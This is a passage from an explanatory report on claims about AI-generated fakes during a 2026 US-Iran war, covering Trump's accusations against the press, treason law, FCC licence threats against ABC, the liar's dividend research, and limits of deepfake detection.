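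Brooking told Tuquero that the United States had "effectively made ourselves blind to this threat". That is probably too strong, because American intelligence agencies still watch Iran, and companies still pass on what they find. Meta sent information about the August network to American law enforcement, and OpenAI shared its findings on the false journalists with the relevant authorities. But the closures left fewer officials whose job was to combine such reports.

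## Did Western news organisations knowingly spread Iranian fakes?

Nobody has shown that Western news organisations knowingly spread Iranian fakes. Trump named no American outlet that had presented the burning carrier as real, and he gave no evidence that any newsroom had dealings with Tehran. He spoke of treason, but no charges were reported. The FCC chairman's threat to broadcasters' licences was more serious, but he made it a day before Trump's post about AI, over a newspaper report on damaged planes.

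### What the outlets carried

Of Trump's examples, only the carrier could support the charge. The rally and the boat attacks happened, so outlets that showed them were showing real events. The story about the refuelling planes came from two American officials and did not depend on a picture.

A Reuters story in the Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that few Western outlets had repeated Iran's claim to have hit the ship, and that several had published articles exposing the videos as fake. Publications on the American right did not contradict this. The New American's *Trump Threatens Media With Treason Charges* noted that Trump had identified no American outlet that ran the footage, and that fact-checkers had traced it mainly to social media accounts. The Daily Wire's *Trump Unloads On 'Corrupt Media Outlets' That Parrot Iranian Misinformation* sided with Trump, but it linked only *The Wall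 Street Journal* to a false report, which was about the planes.

When CNN asked for examples, the White House named only three foreign outlets, none of which had shown a fake video. A local station or small website could still have run one of the clips without fact-checkers noticing. But Trump alleged a partnership between the press and a hostile state, and his staff had a strong reason to find an example.

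Some newsrooms were fooled by AI-generated pictures from Iran, such as a supposed photograph of protests that came through the agency SalamPix. They failed to check pictures from an unreliable supplier, which is different from knowingly spreading fakes. Tehran would also have had little reason to plant a picture of protests in Iran.

Public figures also shared fakes, including a former French ambassador to Israel and Trump. The clip Trump shared, of soldiers praying, did not help Iran.

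### Mistakes, quotations and collusion

An outlet can publish a false claim for innocent or guilty reasons, and each requires different proof.

| What the outlet does | What would prove it | Known case in this war |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an Iranian claim as a claim | The article itself | *The Washington Times* on the four missiles, 1 March |
| Presents a fake as real by mistake | The article, plus proof that the picture is fake | Newsrooms that used SalamPix pictures |
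| Presents a fake as real, knowing it is fake | Internal messages, or warnings that editors ignored | None |
| Spreads a fake by agreement with Iran | Messages, payments, instructions or witnesses | None |

Reporting an enemy's claim as a claim is ordinary journalism. When the Revolutionary Guards say they have hit an American carrier, that is news even if it is false, because it shows what Iran wants people to believe. The reporter has to make clear who is making the claim and what contradicts it. Many newsrooms knew the carrier footage was fake because they had checked it, and they told their readers.

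Trump gave only one argument that journalists knew they were spreading fakes. He told the reporter on his plane that anyone familiar with Iran would know 250,000 people would not turn out for its leader. That argument was about the rally, which was real, and is irrelevant to the carrier. He offered no evidence of "close coordination", as Cai noted the same day.

He may have used the phrase loosely. A newspaper can help a foreign government by printing something that suits it, without any contact between them. The White House's defence of the post fits this weaker reading. Its spokeswoman Olivia Wales told Reuters that many in the media were "carrying water for a regime that has killed Americans for nearly 50 years". She was accusing them of helping Iran, which is a matter of opinion, without making the factual claim that they had arrangements with it.

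The invented journalists that OpenAI exposed in October are the closest thing to a documented Iranian route into the Western press. The scheme relied on deceiving editors, so at most it is evidence that those editors were careless.

### The best case for the complaint

Trump's supporters have a better argument than his, and it doesn't require a secret partnership between Iran and news organisations. Iran was running an information campaign alongside the fighting. *The Daily Wire* cited a widely shared AI-generated video of a burning high-rise in Bahrain. Researchers said accounts linked to the Iranian government had spread it. *The Daily Wire* also quoted Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online manipulation, who said that states use such videos to support a particular claim about the war.

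A newsroom that puts Iran's claim to have hit a carrier in its headline may help Iran. Someone who reads only the headline may believe the claim and never see CENTCOM's denial. During a war, that could frighten sailors' families and encourage the enemy, whatever the editor intended.

Others complained that the coverage was unbalanced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it reflected "a dislike for President Trump". Jason Roe, a Republican strategist who has sometimes criticised Trump, told Reuters he didn't necessarily agree with the president's approach, but saw some merit in the argument that the media had played down American military successes.

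These are fair points about headlines and emphasis. But newspapers could not have stopped the carrier rumour by ignoring it, because a clip of the supposed sinking had already spread widely on X by 2 March. If they had stayed silent, fewer people would have seen the rebuttal. A rule against passing on false wartime claims would also have to cover American ones. On 7 March Trump said Iran had bombed the school in Minab, and a newspaper that attributed this claim to him instead of stating it as fact served its readers well.

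### What treason means in American law

Trump hedged when he raised treason, writing that "in a certain way, you can say" the outlets should face charges. The Daily Beast went further than the post when it described this as a call for the death penalty for reporters, because Trump mentioned outlets and did not mention a penalty. But an accusation of treason is threatening even when a president makes it loosely, because federal law punishes treason with death or at least five years in prison.

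Treason is the only crime the US Constitution defines. Article III limits it to levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A court can convict only if the accused confesses in open court or two witnesses testify to the same overt act. The framers kept the definition narrow because English governments had used broad treason laws against their opponents.

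The Supreme Court explained the part about aid and comfort in *Cramer v. United States*, a 1945 case about a man who had met German saboteurs in New York. It held that treason requires both helping the enemy and intending to betray the country. The Court gave a speech critical of the government as one example of conduct that might help an enemy without being treason.

Words can still be treason if the speaker is working for the enemy. In 1949 a jury in Washington convicted Mildred Gillars of treason. She was an American who had been paid to broadcast propaganda from Berlin for Nazi Germany's state radio. Trump had no evidence that Western news organisations had a similar arrangement with Iran.

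Trump based the charge on "the dissemination of false information", which is not part of the legal definition of treason. An American newspaper that printed a fake by mistake, or because its editors disliked the president, would not be adhering to Iran, but one that printed it by arrangement with Tehran might be. The treason charge therefore depends on coordination, for which Trump gave no evidence. The three outlets that the White House named to CNN have a further defence, because treason requires allegiance to the United States, which foreign news organisations generally do not owe.

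No reports had emerged by early December 2026 of prosecutors charging any journalist or outlet with treason over coverage of the war.

### Carr's warning of 14 March

Brendan Carr made his threat before Trump made the AI accusation, so it was not a response to that accusation. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the times of the posts in a letter to Carr (Markey, 2026). At 9:35 a.m. on Saturday 14 March, Trump complained on Truth Social about reports of the damaged refuelling planes. He singled out *The New York Times* and the *Journal*, and said that they and other media wanted the United States to lose the war.

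Carr reposted the complaint on X at 12:24 p.m. and warned that broadcasters "running hoaxes and news distortions" had "a chance now to correct course before their license renewals come up". He added that the law required them to serve the public, and that any who failed to do so would lose their licences. Neither the complaint nor Carr's response mentioned AI.

Carr also argued that changing course would be good for the broadcasters' own business because the public has little trust in the established media, according to This Was News' *News on March 14, 2026* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Examiner* story. He added that broadcasters use the public airwaves for free, a subsidy worth billions of dollars. Trump repeated the point about free airwaves the next day, in the post in which he accused Iran of using AI.

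Markey noticed that Trump had not attacked any broadcasters. The two outlets Trump named are newspapers, which need no licence to publish. Carr was threatening television and radio stations over a *Journal* report that Trump's own post partly confirmed. He may have been thinking of stations that repeated the story, but he didn't name any.

Trump wrote on 15 March that Carr was "looking at the licenses" of some news organisations. Carr had not announced a review of any licence in his warning.

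### What the FCC can punish

The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks such as ABC, and it does not regulate cable or streaming news, as the Committee to Protect Journalists explained in a statement on 18 March (CPJ, 2026). CNN, which Hegseth had attacked the day before Carr's post, is a cable channel. But the big networks also own stations (ABC has eight), and the FCC can put pressure on a network through them.

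A television licence normally runs for eight years. The law requires the FCC to renew it if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations, and has shown no pattern of smaller ones. Reuters reported that the commission has not revoked a television station's licence in more than 40 years. The Communications Act of 1934 also bars the commission from censoring broadcasts.

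Two FCC rules roughly match Carr's phrase about hoaxes and distortions. The hoax rule covers false reports of a crime or catastrophe. A station breaks it only if it knows the report is false, can foresee substantial public harm, and causes such harm. The news distortion policy forbids stations to falsify or slant the news deliberately. Before acting on a complaint, the commission has traditionally wanted evidence from outside the broadcast, such as testimony that managers told staff to falsify a story, because the broadcast alone rarely shows whether an error was deliberate.

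Under either rule, a case about the carrier would require evidence that a station presented the fake as real and that its staff knew it was fake. Nobody has identified such a station.

The FCC's staff applied a similarly strict standard in January 2025, just before Carr became chairman. They dismissed complaints about election coverage by ABC, CBS and NBC stations, along with a petition against a Fox station's licence. The agency did not want to be a "self-appointed, free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism", according to a decision quoted in ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Within days of Carr taking over, the agency revived the complaints against the ABC, CBS and NBC stations but not the petition against the Fox station.

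Carr relies on the duty to serve the public interest. Markey wrote that Carr had repeatedly cited *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, a 1969 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government require stations to give airtime to people they had attacked. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The decision supports holding broadcasters to duties that newspapers don't have. But, as Markey pointed out, the Court also said the case did not involve government censorship of a particular programme.

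Carr once took a narrower view of his agency's powers. On 15 March, a Fox News presenter reminded Senator Ron Johnson of an old post in which Carr wrote that the FCC had no "roving mandate" to police speech in the name of the public interest, according to Mediaite's *GOP Senator Hits Trump's FCC Boss for Threatening Broadcast Licenses*.

### Objections from both parties

Most critics said Carr's threat violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the legal director of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, who called the warning "authoritarian". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, took it as an instruction to cover the war positively or risk losing a licence. Carr had mentioned only hoaxes and distortions, but Schatz's reading is reasonable given the newspaper report that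 prompted the warning.

Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, told Reuters that Trump was free to criticise coverage he considered inaccurate, but that the Constitution let news organisations decide what to report. CPJ condemned Carr's warning and the treason remark. Its chief executive, Jodie Ginsberg, argued that the press had to be able to examine how the Pentagon spends its budget of nearly $1 trillion.

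Republicans were more cautious. The Washington Examiner's *FCC chair's broadcast license warning sparks GOP concern ahead of midterm elections* quoted only one sitting Republican by name, Johnson of Wisconsin, who said he did not like heavy-handed government, "no matter who is wielding it". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, said no government of either party should threaten media companies with enforcement. A Republican senator's aide, speaking anonymously, worried that a future Democratic administration could do the same to conservative outlets.

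The *Journal*, the only outlet named in Trump's post about AI, seems not to have replied publicly. CNN's chief executive, Mark Thompson, said "We stand by our journalism" after Hegseth attacked the network over a report that the administration had underestimated the risk to oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, thought the threat was largely a bluff. She wrote on 16 March that no licences were due for renewal until 2028 and that an attempt to force an early renewal would almost certainly fail (Gomez, 2026, *Stop Falling for the FCC's Intimidation Tactics*). She also said that none of the FCC's many politically motivated investigations had led to an enforcement action. But she worried that broadcasters would give in before the agency had to prove anything.

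Jeanette Hoffman, a Republican consultant, told Reuters that media companies are vulnerable when they need the government's approval for a merger, and that some might rethink their coverage. CNN's parent company was in the middle of such a deal, so the administration had some leverage over CNN even though the channel has no broadcast licence to lose.

### The early review of ABC's licences

On 28 April, six weeks after Gomez said such a move would fail, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, though the first of their licences did not expire until December 2028. The agency had not used this power in more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). Carr told the *Financial Times*, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should".

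According to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026), the FCC ordered the review over possible "unlawful discrimination" in ABC's diversity policies, a day after Trump told the network to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over remarks about the president and his wife. The order did not cite coverage of Iran, but it said the FCC also wanted to check more broadly whether ABC had served the public interest, the same standard Carr had invoked in March.

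ABC and its owner, Disney, sued in August. Their complaint twice quotes Carr's warning of 14 March as evidence that he takes Trump's posts as directives and uses licence renewals to influence the news. The link between the Iran coverage and the review is therefore part of ABC's argument about motive. The link is plausible, since Carr had publicly threatened to use renewals this way, but Kimmel's joke is a more immediate explanation for the timing.

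ABC also argued that the review could not end in its favour, because the law bars the FCC from granting a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires. The commission could only refuse, revoke or delay. Government lawyers replied that ABC was trying to escape legitimate scrutiny, and that blocking the review would harm the public.

The complaint describes two effects of the pressure on ABC. No political candidate had appeared on its talk show *The View* since the FCC began asking about one guest in February. In July ABC streamed a speech by Trump online, which it said it would not ordinarily have done. ABC had a legal interest in showing harm, and neither example involves reporting on the war. But both examples support Hoffman's view that a broadcaster may change its behaviour before it loses a case or a licence.

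On 25 November Loren AliKhan, a federal judge in Washington nominated by President Biden, stopped the early review with a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech. "This is not a close case", she wrote, according to *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026).

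In *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, Commander (2026) reported that Gomez called the FCC "a paper tiger" whose threats fail when someone challenges them. In March she predicted that an early renewal would not survive in court, and so far she has been right. But ABC had to sue to stop it, after answering more than 600 requests for information in the FCC's investigations.

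AliKhan refused a broader request to bar the FCC from "any actions, formal or informal" meant to coerce the network, because ABC had not specified what further threats it feared. The injunction therefore probably does not prevent Carr from posting another warning like the one in March. The FCC said the decision against it was wrong on the facts and the law and that it expected to win the case.

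## What follows when real events are called AI-generated

Trump's staff could not name an American newsroom that had passed off a fake as real. Trump had made the opposite mistake by telling the public that real boats and a real crowd were AI-generated. Such a denial can help the person who makes it even when it is false.

### The liar's dividend

The American legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this advantage the "liar's dividend". It arises when people stop believing in something that did happen, whereas most of the article deals with people who come to believe in things that never happened, such as an inflammatory remark that a candidate did not make.

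When convincing fakes become easy to make and journalists, teachers and fact-checkers warn the public about them, people grow warier of recordings in general, because most people cannot tell a good fake from a genuine video. Someone embarrassed by a genuine video then calls it fake. The audience has no quick way to check, and the excuse sounds more plausible than it did when faking a video took a film studio, so the person escapes some or all of the blame.

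Chesney and Citron concluded that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes. By their reasoning, fact-checkers who exposed the burning carrier as fake also made it slightly easier to dismiss the real tanker fires. Chesney and Citron expected people to use the excuse selectively, since people tend to accept information that pleases them and ignore what contradicts their beliefs.

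A denial can be useful even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which deals with war crimes trials, gives the example of a commander who says that someone cloned his voice in a recording of an unlawful order. The claim can help him even if the judges finally reject it, partly because it can shift the burden of proof to the other side, which then has to show that the recording is authentic. Trump called the boats AI-generated in one sentence, but Reuters needed archive pictures, ship-tracking data and Iraqi port officials to check the footage.

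### Whether Trump's denials qualify

For a case to count, the evidence must be true, the speaker must call it fake, and the speaker must gain by doing so. The burning carrier does not count, because the pictures did give a false account. The boats and the rally come much closer, because explosive boats had hit tankers and a crowd had gathered in Tehran, yet Trump said both were AI-generated. He never identified the pictures he was rejecting, but he also denied the events themselves, and those denials were false whatever pictures he had seen.

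Trump's gain is harder to establish. Chesney and Citron were describing people who deny their own words and actions, and nobody had accused Trump of attacking tankers or organising a rally for Khamenei. But both events were awkward for him. He was asking other countries to help police the Strait of Hormuz while describing Iran as militarily weak, and he brought up the rally while explaining why Iranians had not risen against their government. Blaming AI gave him an answer in both cases. Nobody has measured whether it won him any support, and Reuters contradicted him about the boats within hours.

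The word "liar" also implies that the speaker knows the evidence is true. Nobody can show that Trump's claims meet that strict reading. He said he had believed in the rally until that day, and there is no evidence that he knew the boats were real. On a looser reading, a false denial counts if it benefits the speaker, whatever he believes, because the effect on the audience is the same. The looser reading fits these cases better, though it makes "liar" an unfair word for the speaker.

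Trump's accusation would fit the theory even if it was an honest mistake. A general had probably just told him that an alarming video of a carrier was false. People who find out that a video is false become more likely to doubt genuine footage, and this may have happened to Trump.

### What the experiments found

Politicians can gain support by calling a true story fake, according to experiments that Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarised in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The three political scientists ran five online studies with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two from each party and all no longer active, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about the incident, but in two studies some watched it on video.

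The researchers then randomly varied the politician's reply. In four of the studies, they compared silence with a false claim that the story was misinformation. When making this claim, the politician either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or blamed opponents.

When a politician falsely dismissed a written story as misinformation, support rose by an average of 0.17 standard deviations if the claim appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 if it blamed opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first study, around 44% of participants who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. Even people who favoured the other party became less hostile.

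Video was much harder to deny. Only one of the researchers' four video comparisons showed a clear gain: in November 2022, the version that blamed opponents produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, and the midterm elections had just taken place, but the researchers could not tell whether either explained the result.

It is also unclear how much claiming that a story is fake adds. In the study that tested other replies, the claim of misinformation earned more support than an apology, but its lead over a plain denial was too small to rule out chance. Participants did not necessarily believe the claim, and some may simply have liked a politician who fought back. Belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 36% in the last study, which asked about this most clearly, but earlier studies had found no clear drop. When the researchers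 added a fact-check in one study, the small gain in support disappeared.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a larger effect with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 German participants a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the clip a deepfake, but 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the clip.

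This comparison favours the lie because an apology concedes the incident and may itself do damage, and no group saw the politician stay silent. Doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. The sample was small and mostly students. However, the German participants were less likely to know the clips, whereas half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants. It may be easier to persuade people that a video is fake if they have never seen it.

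Neither set of experiments closely resembles Trump's case. They involved embarrassing moments in the careers of retired or little-known politicians, while he was a sitting president talking about war footage. But he combined the two tactics the American researchers tested, saying that AI could fake such scenes and that a hostile press was spreading them. His audience also had firm opinions about him, which may matter more than anything he said about the footage.

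*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study from Sudan, examined comments on a fake recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, that an Israeli news presenter had posted in March 2024. Only about 10% of the comments mentioned AI. People who distrusted the post mostly did so because it clashed with their political views. They were right about this recording, but judging it that way would also lead them to reject a genuine recording that clashed with their views.

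### The photograph of the graves at Minab

The war's clearest parallel involves an aerial photograph of graves for the victims of the school bombing in Minab. Reuters distributed it on 2 March, and Iran's foreign minister and a spokesperson for India's opposition Congress party shared it, the minister on X. Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer who supports India's governing party, replied to the spokesperson that the picture showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His reply drew more than 600,000 views, according to Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026). The next day he said the same about another picture of the site.

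Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, compared an embassy picture of the burial with Google's map imagery and found that it matched the cemetery in Minab, which ruled out Indonesia. The match could not show when the picture was taken, but Reuters' caption gave the date, and reporters had independent evidence of the bombing.

Readers had some reason to be cautious, because official Iranian accounts had spread the picture and an Iranian embassy had just posted the fake backpack. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told Tuquero that exposing such fakes was giving "ammunition" to people who denied the bombing. The Iranian government had thus made its genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

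Chatbots made matters worse by misidentifying the photograph. Google's Gemini said that it showed burials after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, while Grok, the chatbot built into X, placed it at a cemetery in Jakarta in July 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records both errors and notes that researchers confirmed the real location with satellite images. Someone who asked only one of the chatbots got a specific, confident wrong answer and would not have seen that the other disagreed. Grok's version resembles Jha's, though nobody has shown that he got it from a chatbot.

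Grok had made this kind of mistake before. It told users that a recent photograph of a family in Gaza came from Yemen in 2016. DW disproved this with news agency records and the photograph's metadata, the information a camera stores with a picture. Grok also made the opposite mistake of treating fake footage as real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) lists an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, viewed more than 6.8 million times, among the cases Grok got wrong.

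Jha and the two chatbots misidentified the Minab photograph as an old picture with a false caption, not as an AI-generated image, while other people called it a fabrication. Either claim would lead a reader to discard real evidence. A chatbot's error is not itself a liar's dividend, because the chatbot doesn't benefit from it, but people who want to deny an event can quote it.

Alimardani told Tuquero that the words "looks AI-generated" had become "a low-effort, high-impact way to discredit real documentation". Anyone can say them without analysing anything. Trump made this kind of argument about the boats when he said that you could almost tell by looking at them.

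### What a check can settle

Chesney and Citron doubted in 2019 that anyone would soon build a reliable deepfake detector, partly because forgers can adapt their fakes to beat it. Several kinds of checks now help, but each tests something narrower than whether an event took place.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection tool | How closely a file resembles AI output | Whether the file is a false alarm |
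| AI watermark | That someone used a particular company's tools | Who used them, and on how much of the picture |
| No watermark | Very little | Whether a different tool made the picture |
| Earlier copy | That the picture is older than the event | Who made it, and how |
| Match with a known place | Where the picture comes from | When someone took it |
| Digital signature | Which device or publisher issued the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the caption is true |

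Detection scores are easy to misread when most footage is genuine. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 clips, of which 100 are AI-generated, with a tool that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real clips. The tool will flag 90 fakes and 90 real clips, so a flagged clip is as likely to be real as fake. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points to Scottish criminal law, which requires a second, independent source to support a witness's account of a crucial fact. The same rule would be sensible for detectors, especially when a false alarm could discredit a record of people's deaths.

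A single verdict can also mislead when a clip mixes real and fake scenes. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Troops Captured In Iran* (2026) examined a compilation in which the shots of kneeling American prisoners were AI-generated but other parts were real. The site relied on Gemini to tell them apart, so the breakdown deserves some caution, given Gemini's answer about the graves.

Digital signatures mark genuine recordings instead of detecting fakes. A camera or publisher attaches a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. This protects signed recordings, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that it can also make it easier for liars to dismiss genuine unsigned recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

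If there are 100 genuine recordings and 10 fakes, and none are digitally signed, a recording chosen at random has a 91% chance of being genuine. If 90 of the genuine recordings are signed, 10 genuine recordings and 10 fakes remain unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine falls to 50%. News agencies could sign their photographs of the Tehran rally, but a sailor who films a burning tanker on an old phone probably could not sign his video, and it would become easier to dismiss.

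### Trump's earlier use of the excuse

Before the war, Trump had already blamed AI for unwelcome footage. A video posted on 1 September 2025 seemed to show someone throwing a rubbish bag out of a White House window. A White House official told *Time* that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, but Trump told reporters the next day that it was AI. According to *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), he added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI".

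The stakes were trivial, the remark sounds like a joke, and Trump may not have known what the official had said. But the remark shows that he understood the excuse six months before he said the boats and the rally were AI-generated. It also shows that he knew about AI fakes well before his call to the general, so the call can only have been his "first glimpse" of Iran's use of the technology.

Trump also often used AI imagery. Tuquero counted 36 posts with it on his Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 promoted him or his administration and 12 degraded his opponents.

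Many of the posts were obvious fantasy, such as a video in which Trump wears a crown and drops faeces on protesters from a jet. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, defended it as satire. When a reporter asked Trump about a picture of himself as pope, he said that someone else had made it "in fun" and asked whether his critics could not take a joke. This is a good defence against a charge of deception, but not bad taste. It also applies to a video of talking babies saluting soldiers, which Trump shared on 6 December and which Raw Story covered in *'So cute!' Trump gushes over seemingly fake video of talking babies* (2026).

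The defence is weaker when a post imitates a real source. In September 2025 Trump shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which he appeared to promote "medbeds", imaginary beds said to cure diseases. Katherine Ognyanova, who studies communication at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that Trump can always say such videos were a joke, parody or satire.

### The Kharg Island video

On 30 August 2026 Trump posted a video of huge explosions with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" No attack had taken place on Kharg, the terminal that handled about 90% of Iran's oil shipments before the war. Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) reported that three detection tools rated the video as probably AI-generated, and noted that a person in the scene stays oddly calm. Reuters also thought AI was the most likely source, according to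 UNN's *Trump claimed the destruction of Iran's oil hub on Kharg Island* (2026).

Viewers had good reasons to take the post literally. It named a real target in an ongoing war, its caption was in the present tense, and Trump could have ordered the attack. American forces did strike two launchers on another Iranian island, Larak, that night, according to BriefTea's *JD Vance says Trump's post about destroying an Iranian island*. Several hours after the post, Reuters still had to report that there was no evidence of an attack on Kharg, in a story the Irish Examiner ran as *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026).

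Vice President JD Vance defended the post the next day, saying that Trump does not announce military action on social media and was "sending a message to the Iranians". A threat does not have to deceive anyone, and the Iranian government could easily find out whether its main oil terminal was on fire. But the post was public, and its caption described an attack in progress, not a possible one. Trump had also used the same account in March to tell the public about the condition of American planes, so people had reason to look there for military facts.

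Walker (2026), in *Trump Shares AI Video, Appearing to Falsely Claim US Bombed Iran’s Kharg*, wrote that it was not immediately clear whether Trump thought the video was real. It would be surprising if a commander-in-chief who had not ordered such a strike believed the video, and Vance's explanation implies that Trump knew it wasn't real.

### The praying soldiers

The second war video, which Trump posted on 15 November, was a gentler clip of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway. Thompson's *FAKE Video Shows Deploying U.S. Soldiers Kneeling In Prayer On A Runway* (2026) had traced it in April to a TikTok account that specialised in crowds praying in places such as grocery shops and gyms. The creator had labelled the video as AI-generated. Trump's post left the label out, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's AI-Generated Video of Praying Troops Called 'Absolutely Sickening'* (2026).

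Soldiers do pray before they deploy, so viewers could easily have taken the scene as real. It is less clear that Trump meant to mislead them. Someone had already reposted the clip on X in April, and he may have found a copy without the label. He may also have meant it simply as a tribute. Willis quoted critics who called the post disrespectful to troops on long deployments, but their complaint was more about taste and timing than deception. The video wasn't about who was winning the war, and wrongly believing that these particular soldiers had prayed would do little harm.

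### How much the inconsistency matters

Iranian official accounts had published fakes, and Trump's own AI-generated posts do not make his accusation any less true or those accounts any less responsible. It is also consistent to enjoy satire and object to deception.

The Kharg video is harder to excuse, because it resembles what Trump had complained about. In March he suggested that news organisations could face treason charges for spreading false information about the war. Five months later he published a realistic AI-generated scene of an attack that had not happened and captioned it as if it were under way. The fake backpack from Iran's embassy in Austria, by contrast, was linked to a real bombing.

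Such posts also make later denials more believable. If American forces ever destroy the oil terminal on Kharg Island, anyone who wants to dismiss the footage can point out that the president already posted a fake version.
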